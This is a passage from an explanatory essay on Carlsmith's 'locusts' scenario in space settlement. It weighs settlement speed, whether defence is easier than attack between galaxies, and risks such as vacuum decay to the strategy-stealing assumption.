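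The amount of resources that settlers must burn to compete depends on how many stops they make. Hanson's colonists cross the galaxy in short hops. With hops of 10 light years, crossing 100,000 light years takes 10,000 generations, so selection has plenty of time to work and colonists have a star to burn at each stop. *Space races*, Sandberg's report on settling the universe as fast as possible, points out that long-range settlement involves far fewer generations. If probes go directly from the Solar System to every reachable galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, only the Solar System's resources affect their launch speed. An aligned party could burn a large part of one solar system to match the locusts and still have billions of galaxies left to use. This greatly reduces the locusts' advantage, unless burning galaxies along the way can make later probes faster than direct ones.

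Carlsmith calls locusts a "weird edge case" that he chose because no agreement with them is possible, and he concedes that the physics of space settlement is outside his expertise. He still expects some pressure towards such values, since anyone who comes to value growth for its own sake has a competitive advantage. He proposes preventing such value systems from arising or growing too powerful, for example by limiting who may settle space. He finds this frightening because the limits would require a lot of central control, which people could use badly or allow to stop all experiment and change.

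### Whether defenders could hold what they reach

A commenter on the talk disputed how much locusts would destroy. The commenter thought it perhaps 80% likely that defence is easier than attack in space, in most respects, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter reasoned that resources in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly. Whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of them for defence, and an attacker would have to use far more to take them.

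Distance helps a defender. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there, so a target that has changed course at random is probably safe. A projectile can steer towards its target, but one travelling at 90% of the speed of light arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defender only has to nudge it off course. An invading fleet has to brake, which makes it easy to see, and then fight an enemy whose factories are all nearby.

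Defence is weakest for the best targets, which cannot dodge. Stars move predictably, so an attacker can aim at a swarm of solar collectors millions of years in advance. A cautious defender would have to spread its equipment out and keep it moving, which would make the equipment less efficient. That loss could be large even if the defence works. Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people tell him that defence will win. Nobody has tested any of this, and the commenter's 80% is a personal judgement.

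Even if the commenter is right, easy defence protects only territory that a party already holds. That includes the faster party's galaxies, so an aligned party that arrived second could not take them. The commenter also listed a race to launch probes among the serious ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, because it would disadvantage people who want to reflect before launching.

The same list includes *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter gave about a 40% chance that someone in our universe could trigger it. If so, a party with a tiny share of resources could destroy everyone else's, so the aligned party would have to police every settled region, however large its own share.
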